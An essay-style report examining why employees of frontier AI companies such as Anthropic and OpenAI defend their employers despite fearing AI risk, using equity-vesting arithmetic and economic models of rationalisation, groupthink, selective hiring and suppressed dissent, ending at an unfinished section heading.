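# Why staff at AI companies defend their employers, and what this does to dissent about AI risk

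## Pay, status and ways to object at AI companies

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many of their leaders and staff keep building advanced AI even though they believe it could cause mass harm, including through humans losing control of it. This danger is called AI risk.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in November 2026, drew on more than two dozen sources close to the debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed that their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Staff also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. In September,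 Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads work on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, had written that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI responded by pointing to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed to a delay in training a recent model and to its stated willingness to hold back even to its own disadvantage.

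Several mundane explanations fit the way staff at AI companies defend their employers. Outsiders often explain it instead as rationalisation, which may be right but is a claim about what staff privately think.

### What rationalisation is, and what resembles it

Rationalisation means justifying something one does mainly for other reasons, such as pay, status or loyalty, usually without noticing. Suppose an engineer stays at an AI company because the work is absorbing and pays very well. When a friend asks how she squares this with her fears, she replies that if she left, someone less careful would take her place. People also make this replacement argument about whole companies. She believes it, so she is not lying, and it may be true even though it is not her main reason for staying. A critic therefore can't refute it just by showing that it is convenient for her to believe.

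Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants to reach. It is one way people come to believe their own rationalisations, and economists have built formal models of the process.

The same engineer might say the same thing for other reasons. She might agree with her employer, having concluded after careful thought that the world is safer with this company at the frontier. She might be indifferent and repeat what people say at lunch. She might think the company is wrong but keep quiet. Researchers use the term "employee silence" for withholding a concern about work from people who could act on it. The workforce might also hold unusual views through selection, which means that the views result from who applies, whom the company hires and who stays, without anyone changing their mind. Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people motivated more by the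 work than by the money, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). If the effort succeeds, its staff will believe in the mission from their first day, and their survey answers will look much like those of people who talked themselves into it.

These explanations come apart over time, because each implies a different history of belief.

| Explanation | Before joining | While employed | After leaving |
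|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | More worried, or undecided | Sincere; drifts towards the employer's view as the stake grows | Drifts back as the stake shrinks |
| Honest agreement | Any view | Sincere; changes only with new evidence | Stable |
| Indifference | No firm view | Borrowed reasons, little interest | Little interest |
| Silent disagreement | Any view | Doubts in private, silence in public | Speaks once it is safe |
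| Selection | Already agrees | Sincere and steady | Stable; doubters left early |

The views that people recorded before joining and after leaving are therefore the most useful evidence. Many AI researchers have expressed theirs in papers, blog posts and forum comments. But people can also change their minds honestly after joining, because they see models and test results that outsiders do not. Those who leave are also an unrepresentative sample, since they have their own decision to justify and many still own shares in the company.

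A second check is to compare staff with experts who have no stake. If staff and equally skilled outsiders judge the danger alike, there is little difference for rationalisation to explain. Such experts are scarce, though. Some academics take company grants or hope for company jobs, and well-known critics' reputations depend on their criticism.

Courts have long treated statements against the speaker's interest as more credible than other statements. The doubts that Mills collected are partly of this kind, because Mills's report appeared five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when much of its employees' wealth depended on the share price. But anonymity made the doubts less risky to voice. The report is good evidence that silent disagreement exists but weak evidence about how common it is, since it had two dozen sources, not necessarily all employees, and Anthropic alone had about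 5,300 employees.

Warnings from executives are harder to classify. A chief executive who calls AI dangerous may alarm customers and regulators, or may advertise the product's power and attract recruits who care about safety. The message also seems to depend on the audience. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the document that described the company to investors before listing, and found that it mentioned existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) only briefly and played the danger down. Mowshowitz is a commentator who takes the danger very seriously. If that reading is fair, the company changes its tone for different audiences, and it is unclear which tone is closer to what its leaders think.

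### Salary, shares and the cost of leaving

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity (shares in the company or rights to shares). The equity vests, meaning it becomes the employee's own over a set period, commonly about four years.

Ruth, a hypothetical engineer, joins a private AI company on a salary of $300,000 and receives 40,000 shares worth $10 each, a quarter of which vest at the end of each year. At that price, her equity adds $100,000 a year to her pay. Two years later, a share is worth $50. Ruth now owns 20,000 shares, worth $1 million, and will get the other 20,000, also worth $1 million, only if she stays two more years. Without a raise, her equity now adds $500,000 to her pay for each year she stays. If she resigned today, she would forfeit $1 million, five times what she would have forfeited had the share price stayed at $10.

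If a scandal halved the share price, Ruth's full 40,000 shares would fall from $2 million to $1 million. Half of that loss would be on shares she already owns, so she would suffer it even if she had left the week before. Former employees therefore have a financial interest too.

If Ruth acted alone, she would have much more to lose from dismissal than from a fall in the share price. If she published a warning that knocked 1% off the price, she would lose $20,000. If the company dismissed her for it, she would lose her $1 million in unvested equity. The fall in price might matter more to her colleagues. A thousand of them with holdings like hers would lose $20 million between them, and she would have to face them at work.

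Ruth cannot easily spend her million while the company is private, because the shares have no open market. She may even owe tax on them before she can sell any. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) describes this as a familiar source of frustration at companies that stay private for years. The usual remedy is a tender offer, an arranged sale in which staff can sell shares to investors or back to the company. If Ruth's employer let everyone sell a fifth of their vested shares at $50, she would receive $200,000 in cash. The company generally decides when to hold a sale and who may take part, which gives it some power over people who have already earned their shares.

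Wilson reports that by June 2026 OpenAI had completed at least eight of these sales in five years, worth more than $9 billion to its employees. In an early one, staff sold "profit units", which are rights to future OpenAI profits, at a price that valued the company at about $27 billion (Victor and Woo, *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*). By August 2026 OpenAI was buying back about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion, according to *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The valuation had risen more than thirtyfold, but the gain on each share was smaller because the company had issued new shares in the meantime.

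Some staff keep their shares when they could sell them. In October 2025 OpenAI authorised the sale of up to $10.3 billion of shares, but only $6.6 billion worth were sold, Sharecast News (2025) reported. A sale at Anthropic in early 2026 was also smaller than investors had reportedly wanted, and 金融界 gives as one possible reason that some staff expected a better price after a stock market listing. Keeping shares suggests confidence in the company's profits, though a person can have that confidence and still be afraid of what the company makes.

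Staff usually cannot sell all their shares as soon as a company lists, because insiders normally sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period. Cooley's *shares eligible for future sale*, a law firm's prospectus template, makes staff shares subject to both vesting and a lock-up. When Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company's 2026 results, Fore reports. On those terms, if all 40,000 of Ruth's shares had vested, she could sell 4,000 on the first day, 14,000 some months later, and the remaining 22,000 later still. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the prospectus releases shares in batches over roughly a year.

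At the listing price of $83, Fore puts the staff's combined holdings at $232 billion, or about $44 million per employee. Much of this comes from options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91, along with 1.1 billion other share awards. At the listing price, each option was worth about $80 on average. Early hires pull the average holding up, so it overstates what a typical employee has. An outside estimate that Cameron cites has up to 2,800 employees holding more than $10 million, which leaves nearly half the workforce below that amount.

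This kind of wealth can also shrink quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, so a holder of 100,000 shares lost $2.3 million on paper. Shares in the chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its listing, hurting employees who had kept theirs, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

Two things complicate the idea that staff defend their employers out of greed. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which lowers their personal gain, though someone who plans to donate a fortune still has a reason to want a bigger one. Pay at this scale also makes it easier for staff to leave, even as it encourages loyalty. An employee with $10 million in the bank can afford to resign on principle, so pay alone is a poor explanation for why such a person stays.

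### Status

Status may be part of what keeps people at AI companies. Staff at a frontier company work with models that nobody outside it can use. Mills mentions an Anthropic mathematician who used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years. Anyone who resigned over safety would lose that kind of access the same day. They would also no longer know what the newest systems can do, so their warnings would soon be out of date.

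The field is also small, and many researchers want the respect of colleagues who are their friends and housemates. The work can also give people a sense of shaping history. Someone who believes that AI will be the most important technology ever built will find the work both frightening and important, and will find it hard to do something else.

Publicly resigning from an AI company can raise someone's status among people who worry about AI risk, and critics of the companies can rationalise too.

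### Voice, exit and loyalty

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gave the standard economic account of what people do when an organisation they belong to, or buy from, goes wrong. They can leave (exit), or they can object and try to change it from within (voice). The two interfere with each other. Hirschman's starting point was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from trucks. The customers who cared most about quality had switched to trucks, so the railway lost the people who would have complained loudest. An AI company whose most worried researchers resign could likewise lose its strongest internal critics and fail to improve.

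In Hirschman's scheme, loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave, which gives speaking up time to work. Speaking up is most effective when the organisation knows that the person might really leave. Loyalty can also blind people to problems, and Hirschman thought that those who had given up a lot to get in would be slower to admit that things had gone wrong.

The book's argument about public evils fits AI unusually well. When an organisation produces a public evil that nobody can escape by leaving, its members may stay to prevent something worse, and that reason feels stronger as things get worse. An official who resigns over a disastrous war, for example, still lives in the country that is fighting it. Hirschman had in mind American officials during the Vietnam War, and he was unimpressed by them because they hardly ever used the threat of resignation that gave them their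 influence. He also drew on an observation by James Thomson, a former official, that governments domesticate their doubters. They let the in-house dissenter speak at every meeting, but everyone knows in advance what he will say, and the policy continues.

An employee of an AI company who wants to object has roughly these routes, from the quietest to the loudest:

- **A manager or a colleague on a safety team.** This is cheap and quick, and it depends entirely on whether the listener has any power.
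- **An internal reporting line**, sometimes anonymous, for concerns that the manager ignores or has caused.
- **The board of directors.** At Anthropic, an independent trust generally elects the majority of the board, and staff hold a special class of shares with votes on certain limited matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mowshowitz reads the terms as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.
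- **A regulator, a state attorney general or a member of Congress.** The law protects some of the staff who do this, for some kinds of disclosure.
- **The press**, by name or anonymously.
- **An open letter**, which spreads the risk across its signatories and shows that the worry is not one person's.
- **Resignation**, in silence or with a public explanation.

A whistleblower is anyone who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who could act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Whistleblowers may fear retaliation, meaning punishment for raising the concern, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of equity. A non-disparagement clause may stop people from talking even after they resign. This contract term forbids criticising the company, even with facts that are already public. The Harvard law student Gantt notes in an article on whistleblower law that OpenAI at first made about $1.7 million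 of one departing researcher's equity depend on such a clause.

Public evidence of how staff use these routes comes mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. There is little from Meta and xAI, and even less from Chinese developers. Few leaks or letters from a company might mean that its staff are content, that they are afraid, or that nobody has asked them. Gantt mentions an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees at Meta, as well as at Anthropic and Google's DeepMind, said they were worried about how their employers were developing AI.

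## Three models of how convenient beliefs arise

### Workers who talk themselves out of fear

The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens tried to explain in "The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance" (1982) why workers in dangerous jobs turn down safety equipment that is worth more than it costs. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, such as "I am a sensible person" and "I took a job that could kill me". According to a summary by FEE, an American free-market foundation, their answer is that higher pay draws people into the job, they then convince themselves that it is not dangerous, and so they do not buy the equipment.

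Econlib describes the people in the model as fully rational agents who choose to be irrational because it spares them an unpleasant emotion. The choice need not be conscious. A worker can skip the accident reports, or dwell on the colleagues who retired unharmed.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the trade-off. A job carries a 2% yearly chance of an accident that would cost the worker $500,000, an average loss of $10,000 a year. No protection exists in the first year, but in the second the worker can buy equipment that removes the danger for $4,000, well below the average loss. Before starting, the worker chooses a level of risk to believe in for both years, anywhere from zero to the true 2%. The higher the believed risk, the more fear the worker feels in the first year. But the worker buys the equipment in the second year only if the believed risk is at least 0.8%, since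 0.8% of $500,000 is $4,000.

Each percentage point of believed risk causes $5,000 worth of fear in a calm worker and $10,000 worth in a fearful one. The table adds up the costs of fear, equipment and second-year accidents. It leaves out first-year accidents, which are equally likely whatever the worker believes.

| Believed risk | Buys equipment? | Total cost, calm worker | Total cost, fearful worker |
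|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (the truth) | Yes | $14,000 | $24,000 |
| 0.8% | Yes | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| 0% | No | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The calm worker does best at 0.8%, a belief well below the truth but still high enough to make the equipment look worth buying. This self-deception does no harm. The fearful worker does best by believing that there is no danger at all, and goes unprotected. In general, complete denial pays when

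f × (k / L) > pL − k

where p is the true risk, L the loss from an accident, k the price of the equipment and f the cost of fear per unit of believed risk. The left side is the fear that a worker must put up with to remain willing to buy the equipment. The right side is the real value of the equipment, less its price. For the fearful worker the left side is $8,000 and the right side $6,000. For the calm worker the left side is only $4,000.

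If a law required the equipment, both workers would pay only $4,000, because they could believe whatever comforted them and still be safe. Akerlof and Dickens used this kind of result to argue for safety legislation.

In the model, workers' beliefs depend on having taken the job. *Type Indeterminacy* formalises the same example differently and derives a testable prediction that workers who first choose between a safe and a dangerous job use safety equipment less, on average, than workers whose employer assigns them the dangerous task. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023) makes the related point that if people had to act differently, their beliefs might change to match. One of its examples is that during the pandemic, employees' views on whether it was safe to return to work could follow from what they wanted to do.

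*Priors and Desires* presents a related model in which people's beliefs also depend on how much they stand to gain. An optimist who decides to go on a picnic becomes too hopeful about the weather, but has no reason to misjudge it after deciding to stay at home. By the same logic, Ruth, the hypothetical engineer whose shares rose from $10 to $50, would become more confident that AI will turn out well, even if she learned nothing new about it.

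Evidence from dangerous workplaces supports the theory only in part. Viscusi reports in *Job Safety* that 24% of workers in industries with few injuries considered their jobs dangerous, compared with 100% in the most dangerous industries, so workers had hardly convinced themselves that dangerous jobs were safe. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* describes behavior close to the opposite of self-deception, in which people take jobs without fully understanding the risks, learn about them from experience, and quit if the pay does not make up for them.

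*How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (Seabury, Reville and colleagues, 2005) reviews studies in which workers underestimated the dangers of their routine tasks. A survey of 915 workers on eight Norwegian oil platforms found that they mostly associated danger with disasters and major accidents. Railway shunters, who couple and uncouple carriages, underestimated the risk of everyday tasks and overestimated the risk of tasks with a bad reputation. But familiarity explains this pattern at least as well as wishful thinking does. An AI researcher who uses a powerful model every day might likewise get used to it without wanting to believe anything in particular.

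The model fits AI companies badly because being wrong does Ruth so little harm. A factory worker who wrongly thinks a machine is safe may lose a hand. Economists often measure the harm of a false belief by the bad decisions it leads to, as *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (2020) explains. By that measure, a false belief about AI risk does Ruth almost no harm, since her own danger is nearly the same whatever she decides. The right side of the inequality shrinks to about zero, so under the model she will deny the danger if fear bothers her at all. But so will a dentist or a bus driver, who can do even less about AI. Fear alone therefore can't explain why staff would deceive themselves more than outsiders.

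Guilt might explain the difference. Ruth helps to build the technology and the bus driver does not, so only Ruth has to reconcile the danger with her idea of herself as a decent person. The model works much the same way if f stands for guilt, although guilt is harder to measure. Factory workers on a dangerous production line also revise their views when they see injuries, but AI staff have no similar experience to correct theirs, because nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe.

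### Denial that spreads between colleagues

In Akerlof and Dickens's model, workers deceive themselves independently of one another. In *Groupthink* (2013), the Princeton economist Roland Bénabou asked when one person's denial makes a colleague's denial more likely. He deliberately left out the usual reasons for following a crowd. Everyone in his model sees the same news, so nobody can learn by watching the others, and one person's work doesn't make a colleague's more productive.

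A group shares a project and receives good or bad news about it. Each member either accepts bad news or puts it out of mind, then decides whether to keep working. The results arrive later, and until then members' hope or dread about them affects their well-being.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the news will be good. The effort of carrying on lowers a member's payoff by 1. If everyone carries on, the project raises each member's payoff by 10 after good news and lowers it by 10 after bad news. One fifth of that gain or loss comes from the member's own work and four fifths from colleagues'. Anticipating a result matters a quarter as much as the result itself.

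Members who put bad news out of mind remember good news instead. Those who habitually do this know it, so they are only 80% sure that the good news they remember was real. Members who normally face facts trust their memory completely. After bad news, each member ends up with the following.

| | Colleagues face the news | Colleagues deny the news |
|---|---|---|
| Member faces the news | 0 | −10 |
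| Member denies the news | −0.5 | −9.5 |

Denial lowers the member's payoff by 3 in either column: 1 from wasted effort and 2 from carrying on with a bad project. Its emotional benefit depends on what colleagues do. If they accept the news, they stop work, and a member who also accepts it has nothing to dread. Denial then brings only false hope worth 2.5 (a quarter of the 10 that the member expects), which is less than the 3 lost. If colleagues carry on regardless, a member who accepts the news expects a loss of 8, and dreading it lowers the member's payoff by 2. Denial removes that dread and adds false hope worth 1.5, a gain of 3.5, so the member is better off denying the news.

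The same people can therefore settle into either pattern, and each pattern sustains itself. Bénabou calls this mutually assured delusion. For some level of sensitivity to hope and dread, both patterns are possible whenever

(1 − q)(G − B) < (1 − a)(−B)

where q is the chance of good news, G and B are the project's values after good and bad news, and a is the share of a member's result that comes from the member's own work. The left side reflects the ordinary temptation to believe good news. The right side is the damage that colleagues' denial does. In the example the left side is 4 and the right side is 8. If members' own work determined 70% of their results, the right side would be 3, and in this example everyone would face the news.

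The effect reverses when colleagues' denial helps a member. Suppose bad news meant only that the project would bring each member 1 instead of 10. A realist whose colleagues kept working anyway could look forward to 0.8 from their efforts. That makes the truth easier to bear, so the realist has less reason to deny it. Bénabou calls this kind of optimism group morale and gives sports teams as an example. If colleagues' denial neither helps nor harms a member, it doesn't affect how the member thinks.

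Harmful denial leaves everyone worse off after bad news, at −9.5 instead of 0. It also makes good news less valuable, because members cannot fully trust it. Each member is 2.7 worse off on average across good and bad news. Before any news arrives, the group would therefore gain by protecting anyone who might later bring bad news. Once members have committed themselves, however, a dissenter can only take away their hope, so they refuse to listen. Bénabou argues that organisations should therefore set up whistleblower protection and similar guarantees in advance.

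Bénabou expects denial to be strongest where people share a fate and have few ways out, for instance because their savings or reputations are tied to the firm. Employees of the energy company Enron held an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in its stock, and most never moved that money out, although they could have at nearly any point before it collapsed. Unvested shares tie people to an AI company in a similar way. If the theory holds there, denial should weaken as vesting and tender offers let staff put their money elsewhere.

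Denial also spreads down a hierarchy more than up it. A manager's bad decision can put workers out of a job, while a worker's over-optimism does the manager little harm, so workers have more reason to adopt the manager's outlook.

The theory less clearly explains attitudes to extinction. If AI killed everyone, outsiders would suffer from the staff's denial as much as the staff would, and neither could escape by changing jobs. Bénabou lists global warming among the problems that people cannot escape. Denial about extinction should then spread through whole societies, not company by company. For denial to cluster by workplace, colleagues must share a danger that outsiders do not, such as a collapse in the share price or public disgrace. The theory is therefore a better guide to what staff think of their company's prospects and conduct than to what they think of AI in general.

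The group members in Bénabou's model also agree on what the bad news means and decide only whether to keep it in mind, whereas AI researchers disagree in good faith about what a worrying test result implies. The model doesn't give a firm answer about extreme dangers either. A worse outcome can end a group's delusion, but it may deepen the delusion if the members' fates are closely tied.

### Hiring people who are not worried

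The hiring mechanism described in *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong, doesn't require anyone to deceive themselves. The post starts with a company that must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of 20% of its market share. A company that cared only about money would take the gamble, because the end of the world is no worse for its finances than bankruptcy. The employees would presumably object, so the post describes possible ways the company could gamble anyway, without claiming that AI companies actually behave like this.

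One way is to hire people who sincerely think the gamble is safe. Suppose that the true risk is 10% and that honest estimates form a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so that about two thirds of people give a figure between 6% and 14%. Only people whose estimate is below some cut-off join the company. Their average estimate is

average = m − d × φ(z) / Φ(z), with z = (cut-off − m) / d

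where m is the average across everyone (10), d is the standard deviation (4), φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the share of people below the cut-off. For a cut-off of 8%, z is −0.5, φ(z) is 0.352 and Φ(z) is 0.309. The average is 10 − 4 × 1.14, or about 5.4%.

| Joins if estimate is below | Share of people who would join | Average estimate among staff |
|---|---|---|
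| 12% | 69% | 8.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 6.8% |
| 8% | 31% | 5.4% |
| 6% | 16% | 3.9% |

With a cut-off of 6%, staff on average put the danger at well under half its true level, even though everyone reasoned honestly. The effect is larger when people's estimates differ more. If the standard deviation were 2 points instead of 4, the average estimate at a company with a cut-off of 8% would be about 7%, not 5.4%. Since experts' estimates of AI risk differ enormously, even a mild filter could produce a workforce with very unusual views.

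By the same arithmetic, a campaign group that attracted only people with estimates above 14% would average about 16%. That is 12 percentage points above the average for staff at the company with the 6% cut-off, and each side might reasonably wonder what was wrong with the other's judgment.

A company can end up with staff who aren't worried about extinction even if no manager asks candidates about it, because worried people may not apply or interviewers may favour candidates who seem excited about the product. The post adds that a company could end up with people too shy to speak up, or could accidentally leave staff uninformed. For example, if recognising a danger requires three facts, and three teams that rarely talk each know only one, nobody will recognise it.

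The calculation assumes that the true risk is known, but nobody knows the true risk from AI. If it were 4%, the company with the strictest filter would have hired the people who were right. Disagreement between staff and outsiders shows that selection may have occurred, but it cannot show which group is mistaken.

A bigger difficulty is that some people join AI companies because they are worried about AI. Someone who puts the risk at 20% may take a job at the company that seems most careful, hoping to reduce it. A reply to the post points out that employees often expect their own company to do more good with its power than whichever company would replace it, and that it is unclear how wrong they are. In that case the filter selects people by their opinion of the employer, and staff could be as frightened of AI as anyone else but unusually sure that they work in the right place. If staff at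 several rival companies each believe theirs is the most responsible, most of them must be wrong.

### Silence when the company can replace objectors

Even if every employee objects to a plan, a threat to dismiss dissenters can keep them all at work. Suppose Ruth and her colleague Omar both think a planned release is too dangerous. The company can replace either of them but not both at once. On Ruth's own scale, the release going ahead is a loss of 100 and losing her job is a loss of 20. Ruth's results are as follows.

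| | Omar complies | Omar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth complies | −100 | −100 |
| Ruth objects | −120 | 0 |

If Omar complies, Ruth should comply too, because if she objected alone she would lose her job and change nothing. If Omar objects, she should join him, because together they would stop the release. Omar faces the same choice. Both would prefer that they both object (the bottom right corner), but neither wants to object alone.

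Ruth should object if she thinks the chance that Omar will too is more than 20 in 120, or one in six. This threshold is harder to meet in a bigger group. Suppose ten people had to object together. Even if Ruth thought each of her nine colleagues 80% likely to join in, independently of the others, the chance that all nine would do so is only about 13%. She would keep quiet, and so would the other nine if they reasoned as she did. Large unvested shareholdings raise the threshold. If Ruth stood to lose 100 instead of 20 by losing her job, she would need an even chance of support even if only Omar had to join her.

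However, a footnote to the post points out that dismissals cause delays, and that the new person is probably less skilled, or the company would have hired them in the first place. If the delay gave the company time to make the release somewhat safer, so that Ruth lost 75 from it instead of 100, objecting alone would leave her at −95, and she should do it whatever Omar did. The post therefore advises people not to go along with things they oppose. Senior AI researchers are scarce and expensive to replace, so the threat of dismissal should work less well on them than on most employees.

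The threat of dismissal explains Ruth's silence, but it hasn't changed her belief that the release is dangerous. She now works every day on something she considers wrong, and Akerlof and Dickens thought people would remove this kind of discomfort by changing their minds.

### Telling the models apart

Suppose several AI companies asked all their applicants, including those they rejected, to estimate the risk from AI, and researchers asked them all again two years later.

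If selection were at work, successful applicants would be less worried about AI risk than rejected ones from the first day. Self-deception would produce this gap only after they joined, and the gap would be widest for those with the most to gain. Contagious denial would also produce a gap later, but it would vary by company, with nearly everyone becoming less worried at some companies and hardly anyone at others, even where pay was similar.

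Comparing employees with different financial stakes helps to separate self-deception from honest learning. Two engineers hired a year apart for the same job may see the same evidence but hold shares of very different value. If, across many such pairs, the engineer with the more valuable shares is usually less worried about AI risk, learning is a poor explanation. This test isn't perfect, because the earlier hire has also had an extra year to learn and may have been more enthusiastic to begin with.

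Clusters of belief by workplace are ambiguous too. Bénabou mentions a rival theory in which managers with a strong vision attract employees who already share it, so colleagues can hold the same beliefs without having influenced each other. People who move between companies would help distinguish the two theories, because they should drift towards their new colleagues' views if denial is contagious and keep their old views if companies merely attract like-minded people.

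An OpenAI employee who replied to the post guessed that most colleagues did not take extinction risk seriously. The heads of AI companies have repeatedly warned of this risk in public, so the guess, if right, counts against the idea that staff take their beliefs from their leaders, unless the leaders sound less worried inside the company.

Another participant in the discussion warned about this kind of escape. Whenever a test finds no sign of a mechanism, a critic can propose that it works more indirectly, for example through a vague preference for candidates who fit the culture. Anyone who tests these models on an AI company should therefore say beforehand which results would count against the models.

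## Experiments and field studies on pay, judgement and silence

Nobody can randomly assign researchers to OpenAI or a university and then compare their beliefs about AI risk. Economists and psychologists have run similar experiments on a small scale, giving people a side in a lawsuit, a sale or a debate and then paying them for accurate answers. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) note in *Self-Persuasion* that laboratory subjects who have to argue for a position tend to persuade themselves that it is right. Studies of fraud at real companies involve much larger stakes, but they lack random assignment, which makes causes harder to identify.

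### Reading the evidence after taking a side

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer had pairs of people negotiate over a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision. Both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and knew the other side had them too. Each person guessed what a judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what a neutral person would think fair. They then had half an hour to settle. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, with each $10,000 in the case worth one real dollar. If they never settled, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

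The researchers already knew that people with more one-sided views settled less often, but a quarrelsome temperament could have caused both. They ruled this out by changing only when people learned which side they were on. Half the pairs found out before they read the testimony, and the other half afterwards. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, explains that the design was based on the hypothesis that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

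In line with the hypothesis, people who knew their side first disagreed more about the award and reached fewer settlements. Schwardmann and colleagues, who list the sample as 94, put the effect at about 1.1 standard deviations for the fair settlement and 0.9 for the judge's award, which is large for this kind of research. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and found effects in the same direction but much smaller, about half the original size for beliefs. The effect on settlements was so small that their Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival explanations predict the data, favoured no effect. They still counted the replication as a success. In their data, people's tendency to weigh the legal arguments in their own favour accounted for the whole effect on settlements.

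A student who works through the arguments about AI risk before any company offers her a job is in a similar position to the people who read the testimony first. If the experiment's result applies to her, her views should drift less after she joins a company than those of a colleague who first met the arguments at work. But this protects only the judgements she made before joining. She will see much of the most important evidence, such as tests of unreleased models, after she has taken a side.

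In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff used the same lawsuit to look for a remedy. They asked roughly half of 98 business students to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating.

| | Usual instructions | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the sides' predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
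| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Telling people about the bias had no effect in the researchers' earlier work. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. An AI researcher who is told she is rationalising will probably react the same way, but asking her to write down the best case against her employer might help.

The remedy may work less well than this result suggests. There were only 49 pairs, and plaintiffs also read in their instructions that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, while defendants read the reverse. Participants could have adjusted their guesses because of that hint, without thinking hard about the weaknesses in their case.

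### Private judgement and the size of the payment

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people who argue for a client in public can still keep an unbiased estimate in private. They put 112 people in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. Everyone read about a fictitious company for sale. The advisers first commented openly on their clients' valuations. Then they wrote down a valuation that only the experimenters would see, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the figure set by a panel of accounting and finance professors, which was $14 million.

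The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Many suspected that their role had influenced them, but they badly underestimated how much. The buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their valuation by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

The experimenters also varied how they paid the advisers. Some received a flat $9, some a payment that depended on the sale price, and some a small fee plus the hope of future business from the client. The hope of future business changed what advisers told their clients. Only 17% of advisers in this group endorsed the client's valuation unchanged, compared with about half of the others, and most of the changes they suggested moved the price further in the client's favour. But the method of payment made no significant difference to advisers'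 private valuations. Even those on a flat fee, who could gain only by being accurate, were biased towards their own side. In a further experiment with flat fees, advisers who never met their clients showed the same bias, and a few minutes of friendly conversation beforehand didn't significantly increase it.

The experiment could easily have missed a real effect of money on belief, because it had only 56 advisers, or about nine for each combination of side and payment. The sums were also tiny. A seller's adviser on the performance scheme earned 50 cents for an extra $1 million on the sale price. Chen and Gesche (2017), which Schwardmann and colleagues include in their comparison of earlier work, did find an effect in a financial advice game with 99 participants. A commission for recommending an asset made advisers 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves.

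Moore and colleagues suggest that payment may even protect people's beliefs, because someone who has argued for a client can think "I did it for the money" and need no further explanation. Festinger and Carlsmith's 1959 experiment on cognitive dissonance is consistent with this. They paid people to tell others that a boring task was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, those paid $1 later rated the task 1.8 points higher than unpaid participants did, while those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. Each comparison involved 40 people, so the numbers are rough.

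The dissonance account conflicts with the models in which Ruth, the hypothetical engineer, becomes more confident about AI as her shares rise. On this account, the shares give her a good reason to stay, so she has less need to believe that the work is safe than a colleague on a modest salary would. Which of these is right may depend on how Ruth sees herself. She can accept the shares as her reason for staying if she is comfortable working for money. But if she thinks of herself as someone who joined to protect the world, admitting that reason would be humiliating, and high pay will make her position more awkward.

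Moore and colleagues also gave five ambiguous accounting problems to 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Half the auditors imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%. The cases were hypothetical and the gap was modest, but these auditors had reason to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was headed "Auditor independence and bias".

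*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), an earlier paper on the auditing scandals, used the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals fail to notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If this happens to staff at AI companies, their sincerity is poor evidence that their judgement is sound.

### Debaters who come to believe their side

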